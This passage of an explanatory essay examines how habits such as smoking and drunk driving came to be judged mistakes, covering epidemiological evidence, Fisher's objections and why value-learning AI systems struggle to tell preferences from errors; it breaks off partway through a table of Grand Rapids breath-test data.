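# Smoking, Drunk Driving and Other Accepted Choices Later Judged Mistakes

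## What it means to call a common choice a mistake

A *mistake label* is a widely shared judgment that a common choice is harmful, irrational or wrong. For much of the twentieth century, most people in rich countries regarded smoking cigarettes and driving home after drinking as normal adult conduct. Both turned out to kill large numbers of people, and both came to be seen as mistakes. Opinion has also moved the other way. Nineteenth-century physicians blamed masturbation for insanity, but later physicians dropped the idea. Legislators and parents have to decide how far to trust mistake labels, and lately so do engineers who build AI systems meant to learn what people want.

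*Adult Smoking Cessation*, by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, analyses a 2022 household survey of 27,651 American adults for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Of an estimated 28.8 million smokers, 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried within the past year. Only 8.8% had recently succeeded, which meant staying off cigarettes for at least six months. Most people would say that a man who smokes every day and says he wants to stop is making a mistake each time he lights up, but they could mean quite different things by "mistake".

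### Three senses of "mistake"

A smoker may have a false belief about what cigarettes do. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) describe mistakes in roughly this way, as actions people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. They ask whether 18-year-olds who begin a lifelong addiction are correctly maximising their expected wellbeing or have miscalculated. An observer can often detect a false belief, because people bet on their beliefs. Suppose someone has just watched a fair coin land heads six times and now accepts worse odds to bet on tails. It is far more likely that he wrongly thinks tails is "due" than that he has a peculiar taste for betting on tails after a run of heads.

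A smoker may also know the risks and still fail to do what he wants on reflection. He resolves at night to stop, then smokes at breakfast. Telling him the risks would not correct the mistake, because he already knows them. Nielsen's *When Choices Are Mistakes* reports a laboratory version of this failure. Subjects first reported which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to obey, then chose between lotteries. When their choices conflicted with their rules, they could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rules.

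The remaining sense of "mistake" is a choice that harms others, which may not be a mistake by the chooser's own standards. A drunk driver may understand the danger, accept it, and not much care about the stranger in the other car. Calling his choice a mistake is a judgment on behalf of the stranger. The *own-standards test* asks whether a choice defeats what the chooser wants, given accurate information and a chance to reflect. It can therefore identify false beliefs and failures of resolve, but it will miss some very harmful choices.

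Economists arguing over tobacco policy arrived at nearly the same division. A medical journal article, *The economics of global tobacco control*, lists three failures in the cigarette market: people know too little about the health risks, they know too little about the risk of addiction, and smokers impose costs on non-smokers. A later presentation by Economics for Health (2017) adds time-inconsistent preferences, meaning that people make plans and then abandon them when the moment comes. Better information would not cure this last problem. Some economists, however, have held that smokers know all the risks and bear all the costs, in which case smoking is not a mistake in any of the three senses. Conventional cost–benefit analysis partly adopts this view. *A welfare analysis of tobacco use* explains that analysts usually leave out the smoker's own lost health because they assume he weighed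 it when he bought the packet.

The same label can therefore be right about some people and wrong about others. Nearly a third of the smokers in the American survey, around nine million people, did not report wanting to quit. Cigarettes still damage their lungs, but the label "failing to do what he wants" may be wrong for many of them.

Different senses of "mistake" can identify different choices, even in laboratory experiments. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of finding choices that people could improve. The first identifies specific misconceptions, the second measures people's confidence in their choices, and the third checks whether the same pattern of choice appears in a related task where it is plainly suboptimal. When applied to risky choices, the three methods classified different choices as improvable.

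*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* raises a deeper worry about behavioural economists who treat inconsistent choices as errors hiding a person's true preferences. People may not have a consistent set of underlying preferences. A smoker's resolution to quit and his decision to light a cigarette may both reflect what he wants, with no deeper preference that ranks them. Anyone who says the resolution counts for more would then be adding their own judgment.

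### Two ways for a society to be wrong

Leaving aside for now which sense of "mistake" is meant, a choice falls into one of four groups, depending on whether a society called it a mistake at a given time and whether it actually did serious harm to the chooser or to others.

| | The choice does serious harm | The choice does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Society labels it a mistake** | Vindicated label, once later evidence confirms it | Overturned label, once later evidence or argument refutes it |
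| **Society accepts it** | Missed mistake | Ordinary accepted choice |

People can misjudge a common choice in two ways. They can condemn it as a mistake when they should have left it alone, which is an *overturned label*, or they can accept it even though it is harmful, which is a *missed mistake*. Other labels are *unsettled labels* because informed people still disagree about whether they are right.

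Smoking in 1950 belongs mainly in the bottom row. Tobacco had its critics by then, but their judgment was nowhere near widely shared. This makes smoking an awkward exhibit in the argument where people most often use it. Someone says that society has wrongly condemned many harmless habits, and someone else answers, "But look at smoking." The answer misses. Smoking in 1950 shows that a society can fail to condemn what it should, and it has no bearing on how often condemnation, once it arrives, is correct. (The later label on smoking does bear on that, as a vindicated one.)

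Suppose a society labels 100 choices as mistakes, of which 80 prove harmful and 20 do not. It also accepts 1,000 choices, of which 50 prove harmful. Someone who hears a warning needs the error rate for labels, 20 in 100, and someone who hears no warning needs the rate for accepted choices, 50 in 1,000. If historians later find that another 30 of the accepted choices were harmful, the second rate rises to 80 in 1,000 and the first stays the same.

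So the two errors need separate rates, and the rate for missed mistakes is much harder to estimate. Sermons, statutes and medical textbooks record choices that a society labelled mistakes, but nobody lists everything a society finds unremarkable, and some of today's missed mistakes are still unknown.

### Why a learning system needs such judgments

A *value learner* is an AI system that infers what people want from what they do and say. One standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, uses people's behaviour to infer a *reward function*, which assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. Most versions assume that people choose well apart from random slips. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates the risk with a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model could predict his behaviour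 well and still fail to identify what he values. The concern also applies to newer techniques. The talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* describes how developers now also learn reward functions from human feedback to train language models.

A system that imitates people will also imitate their errors. To do better than the person it learns from, it needs some account of where that person goes wrong. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano urged researchers to pay particular attention to modelling mistakes for this reason, and complained of a lack of guidance on how to tell the good part of a human decision from the bad.

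Two imaginary smokers show why it is hard to tell from a choice alone whether it was a mistake. For both, not smoking scores 0. Arthur gets 4 units of pleasure from a cigarette and will later lose 2 units of health. He weighs both in full, so the cigarette scores 4 − 2 = 2 and he smokes. Bernard gets the same pleasure but will later lose 6 units of health. Weighed in full, the cigarette scores 4 − 6 = −2, so he would be better off without it. But he discounts the future steeply. Under one version of the hyperbolic rule that Evans and colleagues use, an outcome *d* steps away counts for only 1/(1 + *d*) of its full size. Bernard's loss is two steps away, so it shrinks to 6/3 = 2. When he chooses, he therefore scores the cigarette at 4 − 2 = 2, and he smokes too. Adding random slips would not help tell the men apart, because the usual formula for noisy choice depends only on how good each option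 looks at the time, and both men give the options the same scores.

Arthur smokes because he wants to and decides well, while Bernard smokes just as much because he wants to quit but decides badly. A good assistant would buy Arthur his cigarettes and help Bernard quit, but it couldn't tell the two men apart by counting the cigarettes they smoke.

An observer could tell Arthur and Bernard apart by offering each man a cigarette ten steps in advance. Arthur accepts, and Bernard declines because 4/11 is less than 6/13. This test is sensible in practice, but it shows what Bernard really wants only if the observer has already decided that his advance plans express his real wishes and his lit cigarettes do not. A stubborn observer could hold that Bernard loves smoking and also enjoys announcing that he will give it up. That reading is not far-fetched, since VanFrank and colleagues warn that people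 answering their survey may have given the socially desirable answer. What a man says about his wishes is also behaviour, and an observer has to interpret it as he would any other behaviour.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observing a person's behavior is enough to determine what he wants. They model a person as a *reward*, R, which is what he wants, and a *planner*, p, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns what he wants into what he does. His policy, π, is everything he would do in every situation. A planner and reward fit the person if p(R) = π. Every reward fits with some planner, because one can always choose a planner that outputs π whatever the reward.

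That proof takes one line, and a scientist might shrug at it. Many theories fit any body of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit that goes by the name of Occam's razor. The surprising part of the paper is that the habit fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together. By that measure three absurd descriptions come out about as simple as any description that fits:

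- The man wants nothing at all and carries out his habits mechanically.
- His only want is to do exactly what he does at each moment, so he never errs.
- He hates whatever he does and always picks the option he likes least.

Sensible descriptions have a problem too, because each has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour. If the man loathes everything he was said to value, and his planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel and he acts the same way. "He wants to be healthy and pursues it imperfectly" therefore fits his behaviour no better than "he wants to be ill but tends to do the opposite of what would make him ill". Written as a program, the second description is at most a few symbols longer.

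The weakest step in the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the description people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a reasonable description must specify the exact size of every bias, that cultures differ over what is rational, and that thinkers have sought a simple theory of rationality for millennia without finding one. These points suggest that the reasonable description is long. They do not show that a shorter one would generate the same behaviour, as the conjecture requires, since human behaviour is complicated too. Even without the conjecture, simplicity favours the sensible description over its reverse by a few symbols at most, which is weak support for a system that will act on the answer. Whatever a system does when it knows nothing about the reward, there is some reward for which it loses at least half as much as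 it possibly could.

Knowing how a person's brain works doesn't reveal what they want either, at least not without further assumptions. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a different one. Even when the whole program is known, the switch could be coercion that overrides what the machine wants, a release that lets it do what it wanted all along, or a change in what it wants. One commenter objected that a retractable pen fits much the same description and nobody wonders about a pen's values. That objection is fair, but smokers do have wants, and nicotine could act as the switch. It is unclear whether addiction overrides a smoker's preference or gives him a new one.

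Calling a choice a mistake requires a *normative assumption*, which cannot be derived from behaviour and selects one planner and reward over others that fit the behaviour equally well. Such assumptions are common and usually go unnoticed. Köszegi and Rabin give an example from standard economics. A person who always refuses a painful death when given the choice could, logically, be happiest if someone imposed it on her without asking. Economists rightly dismiss this possibility, although none of her choices could refute it.

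People constantly judge one another's rationality, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Shared judgments about what counts as a mistake are therefore one candidate for the assumptions a machine would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful case in which programmers label a few agreed biases and the system then learns to read psychology papers and novels much as people do. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate them, and the system goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond those examples.

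A system that learns from labels of which choices are mistakes also learns the errors in those labels. If a choice is labeled a mistake on grounds that later evidence will overturn, the system may treat a real want as a defect and work against it. If a value learner in 1950 had no label marking smoking as a mistake, it would have kept supplying cigarettes. Part of the remedy is to check the facts behind a label, since calling a choice a mistake usually mixes fact with assumption. Evidence can settle whether cigarettes cause lung cancer, but it cannot by itself settle whether a smoker's resolution at night to quit outranks the desire for a cigarette at breakfast.

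Someone who wants to rely on these labels must therefore first establish that the harm is real, and then ask whether the choice defeats the chooser's own aims or only conflicts with other people's. They also need a list of past cases, gathered by a rule that ignores how the cases ended, because famous reversals can be selected to support any conclusion. They can then count how the labels on that list turned out, and count missed mistakes separately. A new label can be graded by how closely it resembles the ones that held up, and a value learner can weight it accordingly.

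## How smoking was shown to be harmful

By the middle of the twentieth century, smoking was nearly universal among British men. In London, Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, questioned 649 men hospitalized with diseases other than cancer. Of these, 622 (96%) had at some time smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. Doctors did not particularly object to smoking. The first edition of the *Merck Manual*, a reference book for physicians, suggested it as a treatment for bronchitis and asthma, according to *Polonium and Lung Cancer*. Doll and Hill smoked when they began their work, as did Evarts Graham, an American chest surgeon who ran a similar study. Thun (2005), in *When truth is unwelcome*, describes Graham's senior associate smoking a cigarette while declaring that smoking did not cause lung cancer.

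Lung cancer was once so rare that medical professors told students they might never see a second case. Proctor, in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*, counts only about 140 cases in the medical literature up to 1900. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from the disease rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained some of the rise but probably not all of it, since deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals.

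Doctors suspected that tarred roads, exhaust fumes, factory smoke, wartime poison gas and the influenza of 1918 caused lung cancer. The physician Isaac Adler had suggested in 1912 that tobacco might be a cause, but added that the subject was "not yet ready for final judgment". Doll and Hill expected to find that roads and cars were to blame.

### Asking patients what they had smoked

In a *case-control study*, researchers start with people who have a disease, find similar people who do not, and compare the two groups' pasts. Franz Hermann Müller published the first such study of smoking and lung cancer in Cologne in 1939. Only 3 of his 86 male patients were non-smokers, against 14 of 86 healthy men of similar age. Eberhard Schairer and Eric Schöniger confirmed the pattern in a more ambitious study at Jena in 1943.

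Five more case-control studies appeared within nine months in 1950. Ernst Wynder began one of them as a medical student, after watching the autopsy of a man whose widow said he had smoked two packs a day. He and Evarts Graham found that 51.2% of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day for the previous 20 years, compared with 19.1% of other male hospital patients of similar age.

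Doll and Hill's study was the most careful of the group. Interviewers visited patients in twenty London hospitals. For each person with lung cancer, they questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who was in the same hospital at about the same time and did not have cancer. The counts for men were:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| **Men with lung cancer** | 647 | 2 |
| **Men with other diseases** | 622 | 27 |

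Of the men with cancer, 99.7% had smoked, compared with 95.8% of the others. These percentages are close, but the *odds ratio* gives a better idea of the size of the difference. There were 647 ÷ 2 = 323.5 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with cancer, and 622 ÷ 27 = 23.0 among the others. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 14.0.

The table does not give anyone's chance of getting lung cancer, because Doll and Hill chose the sample so that half the patients had the disease. The odds ratio is unaffected by this choice. It is (647 × 27) ÷ (622 × 2), or about 14, whether one compares the odds of smoking among patients with and without lung cancer or the odds of lung cancer among smokers and non-smokers. For a rare disease, the odds of falling ill are almost the same as the risk, so 14 approximates the *relative risk*, which is how many times as likely an outcome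 is in one group as in another. The approximation holds only if the comparison patients smoked about as much as the population that produced the cancer cases.

Thun notes that the methods for calculating and interpreting odds ratios were not yet available in 1950. The odds ratio is uncertain because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers. If there had been four, the ratio would have been 7. The evidence on how much the men smoked was more reliable. Among smokers, 26.0% of the men with lung cancer had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the other men.

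The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer, and might have pressed them harder about tobacco. Doll and Hill could check for this bias because the interviewers had also questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers' expectations had affected the answers, these people should have looked like heavy smokers, but their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer. Patients with other chest diseases did not report unusual amounts of smoking either, so having a bad cough apparently did not lead people to exaggerate how much they smoked.

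Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, thought the comparison group was a serious weakness of the whole method. People in hospital are not a random sample of the public, and if smoking had put some of the comparison patients there too, the study would have understated the danger. Oddly, a smaller share of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled (61.6%) than of the smokers with other diseases (67.2%). Doll and Hill admitted that they could not explain this, but still concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer.

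### Following smokers until they died

In a *cohort study*, researchers ask healthy people about their smoking and then wait to see who becomes ill, so they don't have to rely on sick people's memories. Doll and Hill wrote to about 60,000 British doctors, of whom some 40,000 replied, and began reporting the deaths in *The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Their Smoking Habits* (1954). According to Proctor, they found that smoking 35 or more cigarettes a day multiplied the odds of dying from lung cancer by 40. *The case against the cigarette* describes how Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 in the United States for 44 months. They too found far more lung cancer among the smokers.

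Burney (1959), who was then US Surgeon General, cited yearly death rates from lung cancer for each level of smoking:

| | Deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| **Non-smokers** | 7 |
| **Light smokers** | 47 |
| **Moderate smokers** | 86 |
| **Heavy smokers (over 25 a day)** | 166 |

Heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about 24 times the rate of non-smokers. Even so, only 166 in 100,000 heavy smokers died of it each year, or about one in 600, which helps to explain why people could live among smokers all their lives and not notice the harm. Burney also reported that the risk fell among people who gave up, most of all among those who had stopped for ten years or longer.

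The statistician Joseph Berkson suggested that the non-smokers who took part in cohort studies might have been unusually healthy. If so, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have shrunk over the years as the effect of that selection wore off. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, recounts that Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues checked this in 1959 and found that the link with lung cancer was stronger in the later part of the study.

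To make the two groups as alike as he could, Hammond later paired 36,975 men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day with men who had never smoked regularly, matching them on age, race, religion, education, drinking, sleep, exercise, past illness and other factors. In 122 pairs, exactly one of the two men died of lung cancer. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that it was the smoker in 110 of these pairs and the non-smoker in 12, a ratio of about 9.2 to 1. Drinking, religion and the other matched factors therefore cannot explain the result, although a difference that nobody had measured still could.

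### Mice, cells and smoke

Laboratory experiments had an advantage over the population studies because researchers could choose which animals were exposed to tobacco. In 1931 Angel Roffo, working in Argentina, produced tumours by smearing condensed tobacco smoke on rabbits' skin. Critics objected that he had burned the tobacco at unrealistic temperatures. Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger answered this objection in 1953 by using a machine that smoked cigarettes much as people do. They painted the resulting tar on the backs of mice for an average of 71 weeks, and about half the mice developed tumours, including cancers.

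Painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice showed that something in the tar could cause cancer in a living animal. It could not show that smoke at ordinary doses caused cancer in human lungs. Mouse skin differs from lung tissue, and coal residues were more potent than tobacco on the same test, which was one reason Doll and Hill had first suspected coal and traffic. Experimenters who applied tobacco tar to animals' lungs and windpipes mostly failed to produce tumours.

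Tiny hairs called cilia line the airways and sweep dirt out of the lungs. Anderson Hilding confirmed in 1956 that smoking deadened them in the places where cancers were most likely to develop. Oscar Auerbach examined the lungs of dead smokers and found precancerous changes in their cells, even in those who had died of causes other than lung cancer. These findings showed some of the steps by which smoking could lead to cancer. But nobody had assigned the people Auerbach studied to smoke, so his findings were open to the same doubt that smokers might differ from nonsmokers in unmeasured ways.

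Chemists looked for known poisons in the smoke. Roffo detected polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of compounds already known to cause cancer, and by the end of the 1950s the tobacco companies' own laboratories had identified several dozen carcinogens. These findings made harm plausible, but they didn't show whether smokers took in enough of the poisons to matter.

### Fisher's gene

R. A. Fisher, the statistician who did most to establish randomised experiments, thought it unproved that smoking caused cancer. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he recalled that Britain had tended to import more apples in years with more divorces. When two things go together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. An experimenter can rule out the last two by assigning the supposed cause at random. Fisher did not blame researchers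 for not doing this, since no one could order a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day, but he complained that repeating the same kind of survey nineteen times had not removed the difficulty.

Fisher suggested that early cancer might make people smoke, because a slight inflammation of the lungs could leave them wanting the comfort of a cigarette. This was not very likely, since he put the precancerous stage at about fifteen years and Doll and Hill's patients had usually started smoking 20 to 50 years before they fell ill. He preferred the explanation that the same genes might both draw people to cigarettes and make them prone to lung cancer, noting that people differ genetically and that strains of mice differ in the cancers they get.

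Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 by working out how powerful such a gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that carriers of the gene are *k* times as likely as other people to get lung cancer. If a share *p* of some group carries the gene, the group's risk is 1 + *p*(*k* − 1) times the risk of a non-carrier. Writing *s* for the share of smokers who carry the gene and *n* for the share of non-smokers, smokers would appear to run a higher risk by a factor of

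(1 + *s*(*k* − 1)) ÷ (1 + *n*(*k* − 1)).

If a gene multiplies the risk by 10 and occurs in 40% of smokers but only 10% of non-smokers, the formula gives 4.6 ÷ 1.9, or about 2.4. This is far short of the ninefold difference in the data. A larger *k* raises the result, but never above *s* ÷ *n*, so to explain that difference the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carry it, at least 90% of smokers must, but if 12% of non-smokers carry it, the figure for smokers would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible.

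The observed ratio for heavy smokers was about 60, so the gene would have to be sixty times as common among them as among non-smokers. Cornfield and his colleagues remarked that "no such agent has been found or suggested" (quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis*, 2021).

Their bound was generous to Fisher, because the gene would have to be both much more common among smokers than nonsmokers and very dangerous. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) uses a slightly higher observed ratio of 10.73. A gene that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 10.73 would account for a factor of only 5.63, leaving smokers with 10.73 ÷ 5.63 = 1.9 times the risk of nonsmokers. By the same formula, both numbers would have to reach about 21 for the gene to explain all of smokers' extra risk.

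Geneticists eventually found something like the gene Fisher had proposed. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking behaviour and the risk of lung cancer. Among people who smoke the same amount, having two copies raises the odds of the disease by a factor of 1.7. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, the variants alone could make smokers' odds of lung cancer only about 1.7 times those of non-smokers.

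A large ratio does not prove causation by itself, however. Zhang and Small compare the smoking studies with a famous 1976 study in which Ewan Cameron and the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling reported that dying cancer patients given vitamin C lived about 210 days, while similar patients without it lived 50. Randomised trials later found no benefit. A critic had already found the likely flaw, which was that doctors had judged the vitamin C patients terminally ill at a much earlier point in their illness than the other patients. Researchers spent years looking for a similar flaw in the smoking studies, but the possible explanations they could measure did not account for the link.

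Fisher had two further arguments that deserved an answer. One concerned inhaling. If smoke causes cancer, inhaling it should be worse. Heavy smokers in Britain also inhaled more than light smokers, so Doll and Hill should have found more inhalers among their cancer patients than among their other patients, even if inhaling itself had no effect. They found fewer, and Fisher was annoyed that they left the question out of their survey of doctors. But by 1964, almost every study with adequate figures showed the risk rising with inhalation.

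He also pointed out that women's smoking had grown much faster than men's, while lung cancer had grown faster in men. Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, gives the standard answer, which is that the effect of smoking is delayed. The yearly risk rises as roughly the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking, so it is 16 to 32 times as high after forty years as after twenty. Women took up cigarettes some thirty years after men, and in the 1950s most of them had not smoked for long enough for their risk to rise much. Burch (1977), a late dissenter, objected that recorded deaths had begun to climb in both sexes at about the same time. Better diagnosis would have that effect, since it would find more cases in both sexes. The genetic theory had a worse problem with timing, because a population's genes do not change enough in fifty years to produce an epidemic, as the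 Royal College of Physicians stressed in 1971.

### The Surgeon General's criteria

In 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, appointed ten scientists to review the evidence. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, explain how he chose them. He began with about 150 names, none of whom had taken a public position on smoking, and let medical bodies, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's own association, strike out anyone they liked. The committee reported in 1964. It judged the link with lung cancer by five criteria that it had stated in advance:

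- Consistency asks whether different studies agree. All seven cohort studies and nearly all the case-control studies pointed the same way.
- Strength is the size of the relative risk. Across the cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.
- Specificity asks whether the supposed cause goes with one particular effect. Smoking went with many diseases, but the committee accepted this criterion because the ratio for lung cancer was so much higher than the others.
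- The cause must also come before the effect, which is temporality. Smokers typically started young and fell ill late.
- Coherence asks whether everything else fits. Risk rose with the amount smoked, deaths had increased after cigarettes became popular, men and city dwellers had more of both, and smokers' lungs contained abnormal cells.

The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, even though experiments had largely failed to produce the disease in animals' lungs. It reached the same conclusion about cancer of the larynx, but not about cancers of the oesophagus and bladder.

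Parascandola and colleagues compared these decisions and found that the 1964 report did not use its criteria as a checklist. It mentioned specificity and temporality only for lung cancer. Strength and coherence seemed to matter most, and no cancer with a pooled odds ratio below 3 was judged to be caused by smoking. Scientists have since linked all four cancers to smoking. A second report, in 1982, accepted smoking as a cause of oesophageal cancer but not of bladder cancer, although by then all eight cohort studies had linked smoking to bladder cancer. The 1964 standard protected well against false alarms, but it left two real harms undeclared for years.

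### Why belief lagged

In 1954 George Gallup asked Americans whether smoking was "one of the causes of lung cancer", and only 41% said yes. In 1960 the American Cancer Society found that just a third of US doctors considered cigarettes "a major cause" of the disease. In the same poll, 43% of doctors smoked regularly and another 5% occasionally. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second excludes doctors who thought smoking was a minor cause. Even so, doctors were well behind the specialists. In 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute had called the evidence proof "beyond a reasonable doubt".

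The lag between the evidence and the 1964 report was fourteen years if counted from the large case-control studies, or seven if counted from 1957, when the cohort results were in and a joint expert body had given its verdict. Total cigarette sales in the United States kept rising until 1982.

Proctor lays much of the blame on the manufacturers. The mouse-painting experiment made national news in 1953, and tobacco shares fell. On 14 December the heads of the leading American companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and planned a campaign of advertisements, press releases and friendly research, arguing that whether smoking caused cancer was still an open question. But that same year Claude Teague, a researcher at RJ Reynolds, told his managers in a confidential survey that the clinical data supported a link with cancer. The American Tobacco Company paid for secret animal tests to learn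 whether the leaf or the cigarette paper was to blame, and found that it was the leaf. In 1962 a Reynolds scientist called the evidence for the link "overwhelming" and the evidence against it "scant".

In 1973 the Tobacco Institute had researchers question viewers before and after a single showing of one of its films. The share who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9% to 57.1%, though the researchers could not tell from this test how long the effect lasted.

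The industry's campaign cannot explain the whole delay, because the resistance began earlier. Doll was surprised by the "great reluctance" of doctors and scientists to accept the 1950 findings, three years before the Plaza meeting. Case-control studies were unfamiliar, so the *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated to publish one of the earliest. Thun thinks it also mattered that most doctors smoked. The campaign therefore reached people who had their own motives for doubting the findings. Proctor estimates that millions of lives would have been saved if consumption had begun its lasting decline in 1954 rather than after 1964, but nobody can say how much of that ten-year delay the industry caused.

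### The campaign that came too early

Americans had condemned cigarettes once before. Between about 1890 and 1927, more than a dozen states banned their sale for a time. Reformers such as Lucy Page Gaston, head of the Anti-Cigarette League, warned that cigarettes led boys into drink, idleness and crime. Some also made medical claims. In 1914 Thomas Edison told Henry Ford that the burning paper gave off a poison that destroyed brain cells. The bans were unpopular and hard to enforce, smoking kept becoming more common, and in 1927 Kansas became the last state to repeal its law.

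The reformers were right that cigarettes were dangerous but mostly wrong about why. They could hardly have known about lung cancer, which was still very rare when the first bans passed. The American Tobacco Company's secret tests later contradicted Edison's theory that the paper was to blame.

The early condemnation of cigarettes is hard to classify. The verdict proved correct, so it could count as a vindicated judgment, at least in the states where it was widely shared. But later evidence refuted much of what the reformers believed, so they could also be said to have been right by luck. The classification also depends on the date, since a historian who samples American opinion in 1910 may find that people considered cigarettes a mistake, while one who samples it in 1940 will find that they accepted a harmful habit. It is probably fairest to record the verdict and the reasons separately.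 The verdict belongs in a count of how often condemned habits prove harmful, but it doesn't show that the reformers' method was sound, because the same reasoning about corrupted youth could have condemned almost anything boys enjoyed.

The harm from smoking is no longer seriously disputed, and it includes much more than lung cancer. The World Health Organization said in 2025 that tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, about 1.6 million of them non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke. It estimated that 1.2 billion people used tobacco in 2024. In the United States, where just over a tenth of adults now smoke, the official estimate is still more than 480,000 deaths a year. Most governments nevertheless allow adults to buy cigarettes. American federal law has set the minimum age at 21 since 2019. In November 2025, the Maldives barred anyone born in 2007 or later from ever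 buying or using tobacco.

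## How drunk driving came to be condemned

People suspected drunk drivers were dangerous almost as soon as there were cars, whereas doctors took decades to suspect cigarettes. In 1904 the *Quarterly Journal of Inebriety* ran an editorial on "motor wagons" after a correspondent sent a letter describing 25 fatal crashes. According to a later summary of the letter, quoted by the website Drug Policy Facts, the crashes had killed 23 people, and 19 of the drivers had drunk alcohol within the hour before. The correspondent thought drinkers were more dangerous driving cars than locomotives, and railways had banned their staff from drinking on duty since 1843.

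Whether 19 out of 25 was unusually high depends on how many of the drivers who did not crash had also been drinking, which nobody knew in 1904. If three-quarters of them had also just had a drink, the letter would have been no evidence that alcohol caused crashes.

New York passed the first American law against drunk driving in 1910, according to *The Effectiveness of Drinking and Driving Policies for Different Alcohol-Related Fatalities*. Allsop (2020) points out in *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* that being drunk in charge of a vehicle was an offence even before the motor age, but that this offence was hard to enforce and missed most of the problem, because alcohol impairs many drivers who are far from drunk.

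*Blood alcohol concentration* (BAC), the grams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, gave courts firmer evidence than a police officer's opinion. In 1939 Indiana became the first state to presume that a driver with a BAC above 0.15 was impaired. *CDC Grand Rounds*, a review from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that many states had adopted this figure by the 1950s on the advice of the American Medical Association. The threshold was lenient. Two or three drinks bring most people to 0.04 or 0.05, so a driver might need six to nine to reach 0.15.

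Most people did not think of driving after a few drinks as a crime. In a 1968 federal study cited in *Reducing the Costs of Drinking and Driving* (Reed, 1981), 75% of American drivers admitted doing it at least occasionally. Police often ticketed drunk drivers only for an ordinary traffic violation, and prosecutors commonly let those charged with drunk driving plead guilty to a lesser offense, such as reckless driving. Federal projects later doubled or tripled drunk-driving arrests in some places, but Reed could not tell how much of the increase came from officers charging drunk driving where they would once have written a traffic ticket.

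Society called it a mistake to drive when barely able to stand, but rarely said the same of driving after five beers and feeling fine. A historian counting the choices that society called mistakes should record these two separately, because the second was a mistake society missed while the first was already illegal.

### Stopping drivers in Grand Rapids

Robert Borkenstein of Indiana University, who had invented the Breathalyzer in the 1950s, made the missing comparison between drivers who crashed and drivers who did not. Between July 1962 and June 1963, his team tried to test every driver involved in a crash that police investigated on the spot in Grand Rapids, Michigan, a city of about 200,000 people. They also tested drivers who had not crashed. The team published its results in 1964, and *Alcohol and Road Accidents* (Allsop, 1966) re-examined them for the British government's Road Research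 Laboratory.

The researchers chose comparison drivers to match the times and places of earlier crashes, because crashes and drinking both cluster at certain hours and places. Comparing drivers who crashed at midnight with drivers passing at noon would have made alcohol look more dangerous than it was. The team put records of 27,000 earlier crashes in the city on punched cards, one per crash, and drew about 2,000 cards at random. Each card gave a place, an hour and a day of the week. Researchers went there at that time and stopped four vehicles at random.

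Drivers answered questions and blew through a drinking straw into a plastic bag. The researchers promised confidentiality and told drivers they would rather have a refusal than a false answer. More than 97% of the comparison drivers cooperated. The researchers missed 2,764 of the 9,353 drivers who had crashed, though these were similar in age and sex to the ones they interviewed.

Breath readings for 5,985 drivers in crashes and 7,590 comparison drivers give the following picture:

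| BAC | Drivers in crashes | Comparison drivers | Relative risk of being in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 0.01** | 4,992 | 6,756 | 1.0 |
| **0.01 to 0.049** | 406 | 589 | 0.9 |
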